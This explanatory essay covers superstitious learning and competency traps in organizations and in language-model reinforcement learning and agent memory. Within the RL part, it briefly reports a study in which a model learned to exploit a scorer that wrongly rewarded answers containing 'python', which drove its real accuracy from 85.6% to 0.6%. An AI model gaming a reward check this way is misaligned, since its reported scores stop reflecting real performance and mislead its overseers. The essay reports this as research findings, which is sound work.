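Someone who imitates a winner can copy the winner's methods but not the luck. If the winner took large risks, the imitator may do worse than before. March showed in 1991 that as the number of competitors grows, finishing first depends more on the variability of a competitor's results than on their average.

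Suppose a hundred cautious firms have an average result of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hundred reckless firms have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The best cautious firm will have a result of about 3.0, and the best reckless firm about 5.0. The overall winner is therefore very likely to be reckless, but a cautious firm that copies it will lower its average from 0.5 to 0. The reckless firms also have most of the worst results, but an imitator may never see them because, as Liu and De Rond note, people tend to study survivors and neglect failures.

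Early winners can also keep winning because the people judging them favour them. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) studies an organization that wants to identify the more able of two competitors. It finds that even the best selection process favours whoever performs well early, which makes early luck persist. A manager who has risen quickly may therefore have had more help at every later stage, even if nobody made an avoidable mistake.

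Liu advises learning from the second best, Warwick Business School reports, because their circumstances are likely to be less extreme. This makes sense when luck builds on itself more strongly for some competitors than for others and nobody can tell which. It can be wrong when success is known to feed on itself throughout a market. Denrell and Liu found in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that quality in such markets can dip at middling levels of success. Among action and adventure films, average audience ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again for the biggest hits. Films with middling sales had often opened in many cinemas and still failed to become hits, whereas some films with lower sales were better but had opened in few cinemas.

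## Crediting actions with results they did not cause

Suppose the manager calls supplier A every Monday to remind it of the week's order. A new road has just opened, and almost every delivery in the region now arrives on time, including A's. After twenty punctual deliveries, the manager is sure that the calls work. The manager has estimated A's current reliability accurately but is mistaken about its cause, and can't discover the mistake from the record because there was no week without a call.

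Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term *superstitious learning* for cases where "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but the learner is wrong about how actions affect outcomes. It occurs mainly when success or failure hardly depends on the action. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine fails, so an organization becomes attached to whatever routines it is using. In very bad times, every routine fails, so the organization keeps changing routines without finding one that works.

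### Skinner's pigeons

The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) describes how the birds developed habits, such as walking in circles, based on what they had been doing the first few times food appeared. Skinner attributed these habits to accidental reward. A bird that happened to be turning when food arrived then turned more often, which made it more likely to be turning when the next food arrived.

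John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour throughout the intervals between feedings. Accidental reward should produce different habits in different birds, but most of their pigeons came to peck as feeding time approached. In earlier sessions, some of these birds had usually had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived, so food had not been following pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour that pigeons naturally show when they expect food. Their results make the pigeons a poor example of Skinner's mechanism but don't rule out that accidental reward sometimes shapes behaviour. According to Zollo, a 1987 experiment with people partly confirmed Skinner's result.

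### When both actions always succeed

A simple model shows how accidental reward could work. An agent chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. Both actions always succeed, and each success makes the chosen action more likely:

- after A, new p = p + a(1 − p)
- after B, new p = p − ap

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If p is 0.5 and a is 0.1, choosing A raises p to 0.55 and choosing B lowers it to 0.45. For any p, the expected value after the next round is

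p × [p + a(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × [p − ap] = p

The expected probability therefore never changes, but each agent moves towards one of the extremes. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Its expected value over the two cases is multiplied by 1 − a² in every round. With a = 0.1, it falls by 1% per round, so after about 460 rounds only 1% of it remains. In the long run, every agent becomes fully committed to A or to B.

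The final probability of choosing A is therefore either 1 or 0, and its expected value must still equal the starting value, so the chance of ending with A equals the starting probability of choosing it. Of a thousand agents that start at 0.8, about eight hundred will end with A and the rest with the other action.

Each agent would come to prefer one action and have an unbroken record of success with it, but the group average would look as if no agent had learned anything. With a = 0.5, about 58% of agents that start at 0.5 repeat their first choice forever.

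Slower learning only delays the commitment, and halving a makes it take about four times as long. Learning speed matters more if one action really is better. Suppose A always succeeds, B succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure leaves p unchanged. Starting from p = 0.5, about a quarter of agents commit to B when a is 0.1, but only about three in 100,000 do when a is 0.01, because slower learning gives the real difference time to outweigh early luck.

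If both actions always fail, and each failure makes the chosen action less likely by the same rule, p tends to move back towards 0.5. An agent with p = 0.9 and a = 0.1 has an expected p of 0.82 after the next failure. The agent never settles on either action, which matches Levitt and March's description of organizations in bad times.

Committing to one action is harmless when both work equally well, unless the preferred action takes effort, as the manager's calls do, or conditions change and the choice starts to matter. Full feedback would prevent the false conclusion, because the agent would see that the other action succeeds just as often.

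### Targets that hide the difference

An agent judges an outcome a success or a failure by comparing it with a target, called its *aspiration level*. Levitt and March argue that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. A target set too high or too low can therefore hide a real difference between actions.

Suppose a shop has two window displays. Weekly sales average 100 with display X and 110 with display Y, and in both cases they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The chance that a week counts as a success is then:

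| Weekly target | Display X | Display Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 99% |
| 105 | 40% | 60% |
| 150 | 1% | 2% |
| Last week's sales, with the same display | 50% | 50% |

Only the target of 105 shows much of the difference. With a target of 60, the shop is like an agent whose actions always succeed, and with a target of 150, nothing it does seems to work.

Targets usually change with experience. Researchers often assume that a target, like the estimates described earlier, moves towards each new outcome by a constant fraction b of the gap. If b is 1, the target is always last week's sales, so a shop that keeps the same display succeeds or fails by chance. If b is close to 0, a target of 60 set when the town was smaller may stay in use for years, and the shop will keep succeeding with either display. Levitt and March note that targets that adapt very fast make success almost random, while targets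 that adapt very slowly produce long periods of success or failure.

Copying a target from competitors can have the same effect as slow adaptation. If every shop aims for the town's average sales, a shop on the busiest street will usually meet the target and one on a back street will usually miss it. Each owner may then credit or blame the window display for the effect of the shop's location.

People can also reinterpret the results. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Supporters of a policy may take its failure as a sign that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough, so the policy can survive both good and bad results. Internal opponents and new leaders limit this somewhat because they have less reason to defend past decisions. Promotion based on results makes the problem worse,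 since executives who have risen partly through luck may overestimate their control over risks.

### Bank mergers and unearned confidence

Zollo looked for superstitious learning in mergers between American banks. A merger involves many connected decisions, and its results are hard to isolate once the buyer has absorbed the other bank. Managers may then treat the number of mergers they have completed as evidence that they are good at mergers. Zollo uses the term *confidence trap* for cases where experience increases confidence faster than competence. This differs somewhat from Levitt and March's concept, because the manager may be wrong about whether an action succeeded, as well as about why.

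In 1996, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest American bank holding companies. The main analysis covers 167 mergers by 29 banks between 1986 and 1995. One manager at each bank rated its mergers from "many problems" to "great". For each merger, Zollo measured the bank's perceived past success as the share of its earlier mergers with a good rating. Zollo measured actual performance by the buyer's stock return over the three years after the merger, relative to firms of similar size and valuation.

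The managers' ratings had almost no correlation with these returns (0.06). Banks whose managers rated earlier mergers as more successful did worse after the next one. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived success was associated with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower.

The link was stronger among banks with more merger experience. It was weaker among banks that had written down more of what they knew, in the form of checklists, manuals and planning models, and among those that had bought a wider mix of strong and weak banks. Zollo's full model implies the following differences in return for one standard deviation more perceived success:

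| Type of bank | Difference in return |
|---|---|
| Average in all three respects | −14 points |
| One standard deviation more experience | −32 points |
| One standard deviation more written tools | +5 points |
| One standard deviation more varied experience | 0 points |

Zollo suggests that writing a manual forces managers to explain why they think an action works, and that experience with varied mergers discourages them from handling every merger the same way. The 2009 version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, reports the same pattern.

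Zollo considers two other explanations for the basic negative link. One is regression to the mean, but even if results were pure luck, a good record would predict an average next merger, not a bad one. The other is that banks with poor records look harder for improvements. Zollo treats the stronger link among experienced banks as better evidence of superstition, but a bank with many disappointing mergers may also have more to learn from.

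Other explanations are possible. Successful buyers may have taken the best targets first, or gone on to attempt harder mergers. Banks with many manuals may be better managed. The managers gave their ratings after all the mergers had taken place, so the ratings may not reflect how confident they were when they made each decision. The three-year periods also overlap for banks that bought often, so the 167 mergers provide fewer than 167 independent results. The findings fit Zollo's theory, but they don't show that confidence caused the poor returns.

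### False credit in reinforcement learning

A similar error can arise in outcome-reward reinforcement learning, which makes a model's attempts more likely when their final result scores well. *Policy-gradient* methods do this by adjusting the model's parameters in proportion to the reward. Suppose a model chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its only parameter. If every action earns a reward of 1, the simplest version of the method changes x as follows:

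- after A, x rises by η(1 − p)
- after B, x falls by ηp

η is the step size. The expected change is zero, but the model still becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. With p = 0.5 and η = 1, choosing A once raises its probability to 62%.

The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward. The baseline works like an aspiration level. If every reward is 1 and the baseline is also 1, the agent does not change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO, a widely used method, does this. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. A group in which every response succeeds therefore has no effect on the model.

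A baseline doesn't identify which part of a response led to its success. GRPO gives every word in a response equal credit, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. Over many responses, this error tends to average out if the detour is equally common in right and wrong solutions. Lucky guesses also earn false credit. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can reach the right option by faulty reasoning and still receive the reward.

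### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialized in mathematics, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding each response by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect solution raised it by 24.1. The coin-toss and incorrect-answer rewards usually did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, or made them worse.

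Before training with spurious rewards, the Qwen model wrote code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and in only 28% of the others. After the training, it wrote code in around 90% or more of its answers. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, whereas the same sentence lowered one Llama model's score by more than 21 points. Much of the improvement from training therefore seems to have come from strengthening an existing habit that happened to help.

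It is less clear why random rewards strengthen that habit, because their direct effects cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. A 20% limit lets a word's probability rise from 60% to 72%, but from 1% to only 1.2%. This could favour what the model already does often. In their experiments, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains without clipping, although some runs still improved.

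Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They calculate that the direct effect of clipping is too weak to teach the model anything useful, and they report gains in some Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue instead that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer opportunities to reinforce mistakes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen test problems during earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the rewards activate memorized answers.

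Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of an OLMo model, one slightly later in development, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version improved more, by an average of 4.5 points compared with 0.6 on one set of responses, and 13.7 compared with 2.9 on the other. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference either. Mao and colleagues conclude that the result depends on what the model can nearly do already and on what the prompt elicits.

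Results also varied greatly from run to run. In one group of 16 runs, the later version's score rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but by only 4.5 points on average. One might expect this from a reward with no consistent direction, since a few runs will drift towards something useful.

Some researchers doubt that the original gains show much improvement in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least do better than the untrained model does with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise Qwen's starting score considerably. In their paper's revised summary, they state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect improved capability.

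These experiments also showed how researchers can learn superstitiously. If almost any reward improves a Qwen model, a team that tests a new reward only on Qwen will see it succeed and may credit the reward's design. Shao and colleagues tested two recently proposed training methods on other models and found that the methods often gave no improvement. They recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with random rewards.

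Random errors in rewards do less harm than errors a model can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, reports that one model reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. In another experiment, a scorer wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The word did cause the reward, so the model had correctly learned how to earn it, but not how to solve the problems.

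### Wrong lessons in an agent's memory

Some language-model agents learn without changing their parameters. After each task, they write a lesson in a memory file, which they read before later tasks. A mistaken lesson can keep an agent from trying the action that would reveal the mistake, as in the hot stove effect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request to another program always fails, and so never makes it again.

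*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance results produce bad lessons. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log of hundreds of earlier runs showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. A language model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

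In these sessions, the eleven models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson therefore changed decisions even though the models had much better evidence available. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so switching tools could be a reasonable precaution against a continuing fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and about 4 in tasks where the log contained that statement.

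Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and in the later session the model wrongly applied it to its first choice in a new run.

Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, perhaps because the long log made it obvious which tool was better. An agent without such a log would be more easily misled by lucky successes. A reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%, and a neutral instruction that allowed the model to say that no change was needed reduced it to 3.1%. Neither remedy worked for every model.

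The feedback may also contain too little information about what went wrong. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, that was told only whether it had completed a simulated household task. In 16 of the 50 tasks that it failed at first, the agent kept writing nearly the same explanation for its failure. None of its 121 explanations for these tasks mentioned the right object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, it wrote about a tomato and a microwave fourteen times, although it saw the correct instructions before every attempt.

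The false explanations were often not the main obstacle. When Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory before each attempt, it immediately solved two of the 16 tasks, which had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. An automatic list of failed actions raised the share of explanations naming the right object to 86%, but the agent solved only three tasks.

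Agents that store whole attempts instead of written lessons can copy their earlier mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task resembled a stored one, an agent tended to produce a similar answer. If the old answer was wrong, the agent could repeat the error and then store it again. They compared four rules for what to keep, mostly using the model GPT-4o mini:

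| Attempts added to memory | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Storing only correct attempts did best, and storing everything did worse than adding nothing. But an agent at work usually has no correct answers to check its attempts against. Approval by a language model was less reliable, and it even lowered the success rate in driving. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent judging its own attempts can approve an answer because of the same misunderstanding that produced it. One proposed remedy is to have other models judge the attempts and to store only the lessons they agree on.

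A lesson can also be right about the task it came from but wrong elsewhere. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that written lessons often help with closely related tasks and do harm on tasks that look similar but need a different approach. Broad lessons do more harm than specific ones, and errors build up when the agent keeps every lesson that improves its result on the original task. The paper proposes testing each lesson on similar tasks, on cases where it shouldn't apply and on tasks the agent has already solved, and storing it only if the results support it.

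## How practice locks in inferior methods

In the cases so far, an option's average outcome did not depend on how often the agent chose it. But many methods work better with practice. Office staff who have used one accounting program for years know its shortcuts and faults, and would at first work more slowly with any other program, even a better one. Levitt and March describe a *competency trap*, in which good results with an inferior method lead an organization to keep practising it, so the organization never gains enough experience with a better method to make that method worth using.

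A simple formula for the effect of practice shows how this can happen. On the nth use of a program, the office gets

return = potential × n / (n + 10)

A program's return reaches half of its potential on the tenth use and gets closer to the full potential after that. Program A has a potential of 10, and the office has used it 30 times, so it now returns 7.5. Program B has a potential of 14, but it returns only 1.3 on its first use and doesn't pass 7.5 until the twelfth.

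The office loses more by switching than these figures show, because it would also have kept improving with A. B therefore doesn't overtake A until its 14th use. By then the office has lost a total of 33 compared with staying with A, and it breaks even on the 37th use. If the office values each use at 95% of the one before, it does better to stay with A forever, even if it knows the potential of both methods, but at 97% it does better to switch.

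### Correct estimates that still mislead

The office can fall into this trap without measuring anything wrong. Its estimates of 7.5 for A and 1.3 for B are right for its present skill, but it mistakenly treats the 1.3 as a sign of what B could yield after practice.

In the hot stove effect, by contrast, an option's true average is fixed, and the agent underrates it because of bad luck. Full feedback corrects that error, but it would not help the office, because it would only show what a beginner would have got from B, which is 1.3 every week. The office needs to see the results of someone who has already practised with B.

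The competency trap is related to the hot stove effect. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compared options that start low and improve with practice to options of equal expected value that start high and decline. Even a rational learner with foresight, following the best possible balance of exploration and exploitation, learned to prefer the options that decline. They attribute this to the same asymmetry that produces the hot stove effect. An agent that overrates a declining option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates an improving option stops using it and so doesn't learn that it was wrong.

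Even an agent with foresight can have good reason to give up on a method that improves. Most methods that look poor at first stay poor, as Denrell points out in an article for Warwick Business School, so trying all of them for long enough would lead to large losses. If the office will use a program 100 more times, switching to one like B would gain it 195 in total. If the new program never yields more than 1.3, and the office needs five uses to find that out, it loses 40 on the trial. Trying new programs is therefore worthwhile only if more than about one in six is like B. If only one in ten is, the office should stay with A, although it will miss the occasional better program.

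Denrell concludes that only managers with an irrational belief in persistence will avoid the trap, and that firms should not try to avoid it. This goes too far for an office that can easily ask another one how B works after a year. The argument is stronger for a new product or technology that nobody has mastered yet.

Skills can also fade without use. In *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, Fryer and Harms analysed a choice between a safe option and a risky one that improves when the agent chooses it and gets worse when the agent chooses the safe one, with occupations and job search in mind. The best strategy is a stopping rule, under which the agent invests in the risky option up to some point and then gives it up. Waiting for a better moment to practise makes the risky option less attractive, because it gets worse while the agent uses the safe one.

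### When the trap is likely

According to Levitt and March, competency traps do the most harm when newer methods are better than older ones, because an organization has then had the most practice with the worst method. How likely the organization is to persist depends on how much better the new method is. The following figures show when a new program would overtake the 7.5 that the office now gets from A:

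| Potential of the new program | Return on first use | First use that yields more than 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1 | 17th |
| 14 | 1.3 | 12th |
| 20 | 1.8 | 7th |
| 30 | 2.7 | 4th |
| 90 | 8.2 | 1st |

A greedy office would switch only in the last case. An office willing to put up with a few bad weeks would also discover a program with three times A's potential, but it might still miss one that is 40% better.

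The speed of learning also matters, in two opposite ways. Levitt and March take this point from a 1985 work by Herriott, Levinthal and March, who simulated organizations that simultaneously learn which activity to choose and how to carry it out. Learning a new method quickly lowers the risk of getting trapped in an inferior one. If the 10 in the formula were 2 for program B, its first use would yield 4.7 and its third would yield more than 7.5.

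Fast learning between methods raises the risk, because the organization settles on one before it has practised both enough to compare their potentials. This can happen even if it starts with no experience of either. Suppose an easy method has a potential of 10 and a learning constant of 2, while a hard one has a potential of 14 and a learning constant of 10. After five uses of each, the easy method yields 7.1 and the hard one 4.7. The hard method catches up after 18 uses of each, when both yield 9. An organization that commits before then will choose the method with less potential, even though its comparison is fair and contains no noise.

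Practice can also reduce the pressure to look for something better. In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) argue that learning at one level of an organization replaces learning at another. In their example, a defence manufacturer's home market shrinks, and its operating managers may find foreign buyers for the same weapons. This solves the immediate problem and lets the firm put off deciding whether to make something else.

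### Success traps and failure traps

Levinthal and March call this pattern, in which exploitation drives out exploration, the *success trap*. Each use of the favourite method makes the next use more productive, so experimenting with anything else means giving up more and more output. Managers who frequently change jobs have even less reason to experiment, since their successors will get the benefits.

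The trap depends partly on the organization's target, or aspiration level. March noted that researchers commonly assume organizations search less when their best known method is slightly above the target and more when it is below. An office with a target of 7 is satisfied with method A's return of 7.5. If the target quickly rose to 9, the same return would count as a failure and the office would start looking for alternatives. Levinthal and March mention two ways out of the success trap: fast-rising targets and false feedback that makes exploration look more valuable than it is.

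But an organization can also explore too much. In the *failure trap*, it drops each new method before practising it enough to benefit, then tries another that also disappoints. Levinthal and March say this can continue because most new ideas are bad, even good ones do poorly at first, and aspirations fall more slowly than they rise.

An office that replaces its program after every five uses would be in such a trap. Even if every new program had a potential of 14, the office would average a return of only 3.1, less than half its return with A. It would see a series of failures and might conclude that none of the programs was any good. Lowering its target would help by making the office more likely to keep one program long enough to learn it. An exceptionally good new program would also end the cycle.

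The same office could therefore experiment too little or too much. In both traps it judges a new method by its first results, but in the success trap it has a practised method to return to.

### Factories, cars and keyboards

There is good evidence that practice improves performance. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of building an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the relationship as

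cost of the nth airframe = cost of the first × n^(−a)

If a is 0.32, each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost by a fifth. Similar curves fit many other products, although the speed of learning differs considerably between industries. Most of the studies find that accumulated production explains more of the improvement than the scale of production, new technology or the experience of individual workers.

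These curves show how much practice can protect an old design. Suppose a factory has built 1,000 aircraft of one design, and a new design would be 30% cheaper to build after the same amount of practice. With a = 0.32, the old design's cost per aircraft has fallen by 89%. The first aircraft of the new design would cost more than six times as much as the next one of the old design, and the factory would have to build about 330 of the new design before its cost per aircraft fell to the old design's present level.

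This calculation assumes that the factory has to start from the beginning, but in practice some skills carry over. Levinthal and March cite studies in which lessons from experience transferred between operating units and between activities. The trap is weaker when the two methods have more in common.

Proving that practice has kept a firm from a better method is much harder, because nobody sees how well the firm would have done after switching. The evidence is mostly individual cases. Levinthal and March's example is the Ford Motor Company, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T. Switching to the Model A was so difficult that Ford had to shut its factory for a considerable period. This shows that skill with one product can make a change expensive, but not that Ford should have changed earlier, since making the Model T efficiently had also brought the company large gains.

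In *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, an interview published by the University of Pennsylvania's Mack Institute, a researcher points out that firms don't acquire experience at random, but accumulate it in activities that suit the capabilities they already have. A firm that has licensed many products, for example, may have been good at licensing from the start. A statistical comparison of experienced and inexperienced firms would then exaggerate the effect of practice, and therefore the strength of the trap.

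Delays add to the problem in factories. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman's *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* discusses organizations that divide resources between activities whose results arrive at different times. An extra hour of production raises output today, but an hour spent improving the process may not raise it for months. Managers who learn from recent results can therefore keep working harder at the old process even when improving it would eventually produce more.

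Levitt and March mention the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar examples of society-wide competency traps. The keyboard example is disputed. In the usual story, the rival Dvorak layout is faster, but typists learned the standard layout because most machines had it, and manufacturers kept making it because typists had learned it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak.

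A trained typist will be slow on any unfamiliar keyboard, so the fact that few people switch doesn't show which layout is faster. A fair test would compare typists with equal practice on each layout. Even if Dvorak were slightly faster, trained typists could still be sensible not to switch, because they might never recover the time spent retraining. Beginners would have more to gain, but they would have to find Dvorak keyboards wherever they worked.

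Being locked into an inferior method can hurt a firm without hurting the economy. Levinthal and March suggest that rigid firms exploit what they know while it is useful and then give way to new firms with other skills. This replacement can be an efficient way to combine practice with change. It works less well when every firm waits to copy others' successful experiments, because few firms then experiment.

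### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning can produce a similar lock-in. GRPO compares the reward for each of a model's attempts at a problem with the average reward for all the attempts in the group. If one attempt out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the difference is +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure.

If all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model does not change, just as when all four succeed. It does not even learn which failure came closest to a solution. Training therefore does not reinforce a method that would solve the problem but that the model hardly ever tries.

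If each attempt has a probability q of succeeding, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

If a method succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4% in a group of 4 attempts and 47% in a group of 64. An unpractised method with a low success rate is therefore rarely strengthened, while a familiar method that usually works is strengthened often.

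The comparison with competency traps is limited because practice improves a method's results in the accounting example, whereas success in this training makes the model more likely to use a method. In both cases, a method must already work often enough before it gets the experience it needs.

### A key that stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested when a rare method can escape this problem. They built a text game in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed try with the key looks the same in both cases.

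If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

after k failures of the key. That is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the player has one try left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%, because the key would then work less often than the hammer. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

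Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player whose probability of choosing the hammer equaled the probability that the lock had changed. The models learned to do nearly the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

Reinforcement learning made the model more decisive rather than more stubborn, even though the key worked in most of the rewarded games. Training lowered the model's probability of choosing the hammer after one failure, when the key is still the better bet, from 22% to 10%. It raised that probability after two failures from 56% to 77%. On new problems, training closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

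The result was different when the models had rarely seen anyone switch to the hammer in time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, when it was too late for switching to matter. When the hammer was chosen in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, the models still learned to switch in nine out of ten training runs with small groups. When it was chosen in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, they did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs. Training even cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

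### Counting successful groups

Near this boundary, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine of the game's tested rules or for none of them. Each rule had its own obstacle and usual tool. The model learned to switch for none of the rules in 138 of 210 training runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of choosing that tool rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures.

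Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict a run's chances before it started. They calculated the chance that each group of attempts would contain at least one timely and successful use of the new tool, and added up these chances over the whole run. When this expected number of successful groups, D, was about 35, half of the runs learned to switch. With D at about 10, one in ten did, and with D at about 80, nine in ten. The formula they fitted to 400 runs is

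chance of learning = 1 − e^(−e^(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

This explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. At the highest hammer frequency tested, nine out of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only three did with groups of 64 and one with groups of 256.

The following example uses their budget of 102,400 attempts and assumes that the hammer has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at a changed lock. In the real models, this chance varied from problem to problem.

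| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Chance of at least one success | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 8% | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 320 | 28% | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 80 | 73% | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 99% | 20 | 25% |

A large group is more likely to contain a success, but there are fewer large groups, and a second success in the same group adds little. If successes are so rare that even a large group almost never has two, group size hardly matters.

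With more training attempts, an agent can therefore learn a method that looked impossible to learn. For the hammer that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the training with four and eight times as many attempts. Fifteen of 20 runs learned to switch, and the formula had predicted 15.1. For a hammer ten times rarer, they estimate that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts.

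Showing the model the same problems again also helped. With groups of 256, only one of ten runs succeeded when the model saw 400 problems once, but all ten did when it saw each problem eight times, which took eight times as many attempts. Another test, with groups of four, kept the number of groups the same but showed the model fewer problems more often. Six of ten runs succeeded when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each one 32 times. The model got better at a problem as it practised, so it was more likely to succeed when the problem returned.

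When the researchers instead split one budget into several fresh starts from the original model, the share of cases in which any run succeeded fell from nine in ten with a single run to three in ten with eight. The model lost its practice at each restart, like the office that changes its program after every five uses. Continuing a run that had not yet learned to switch worked in 21 of 30 cases, so strengthening the key earlier had not permanently trapped the model.

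Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried thirteen versions of the training, and in all of them the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of successful attempts or solved problems. The number of successful groups required varied between versions. A lower learning rate, for example, made it two to three times as large, so the figure of 35 is specific to this game and this method. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters. The researchers could not repeat the training with OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, because it could not play whole games reliably enough.

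### Does the training narrow what a model can solve?

Yang Yue and colleagues began a debate about larger models in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that training with outcome rewards made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts. According to Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the trained models rarely solved anything that the original models couldn't solve with many attempts.

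Training can raise a model's average success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on the first attempt has risen from 25.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 63% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

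Such a loss would be like the falling probability of the hammer, because the training strengthens the approach that usually works, and a rare approach that some problems need becomes rarer. Other research also finds that models build on what they can already do. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on known data. Reinforcement learning then made these models converge on one of the answer formats in that data.

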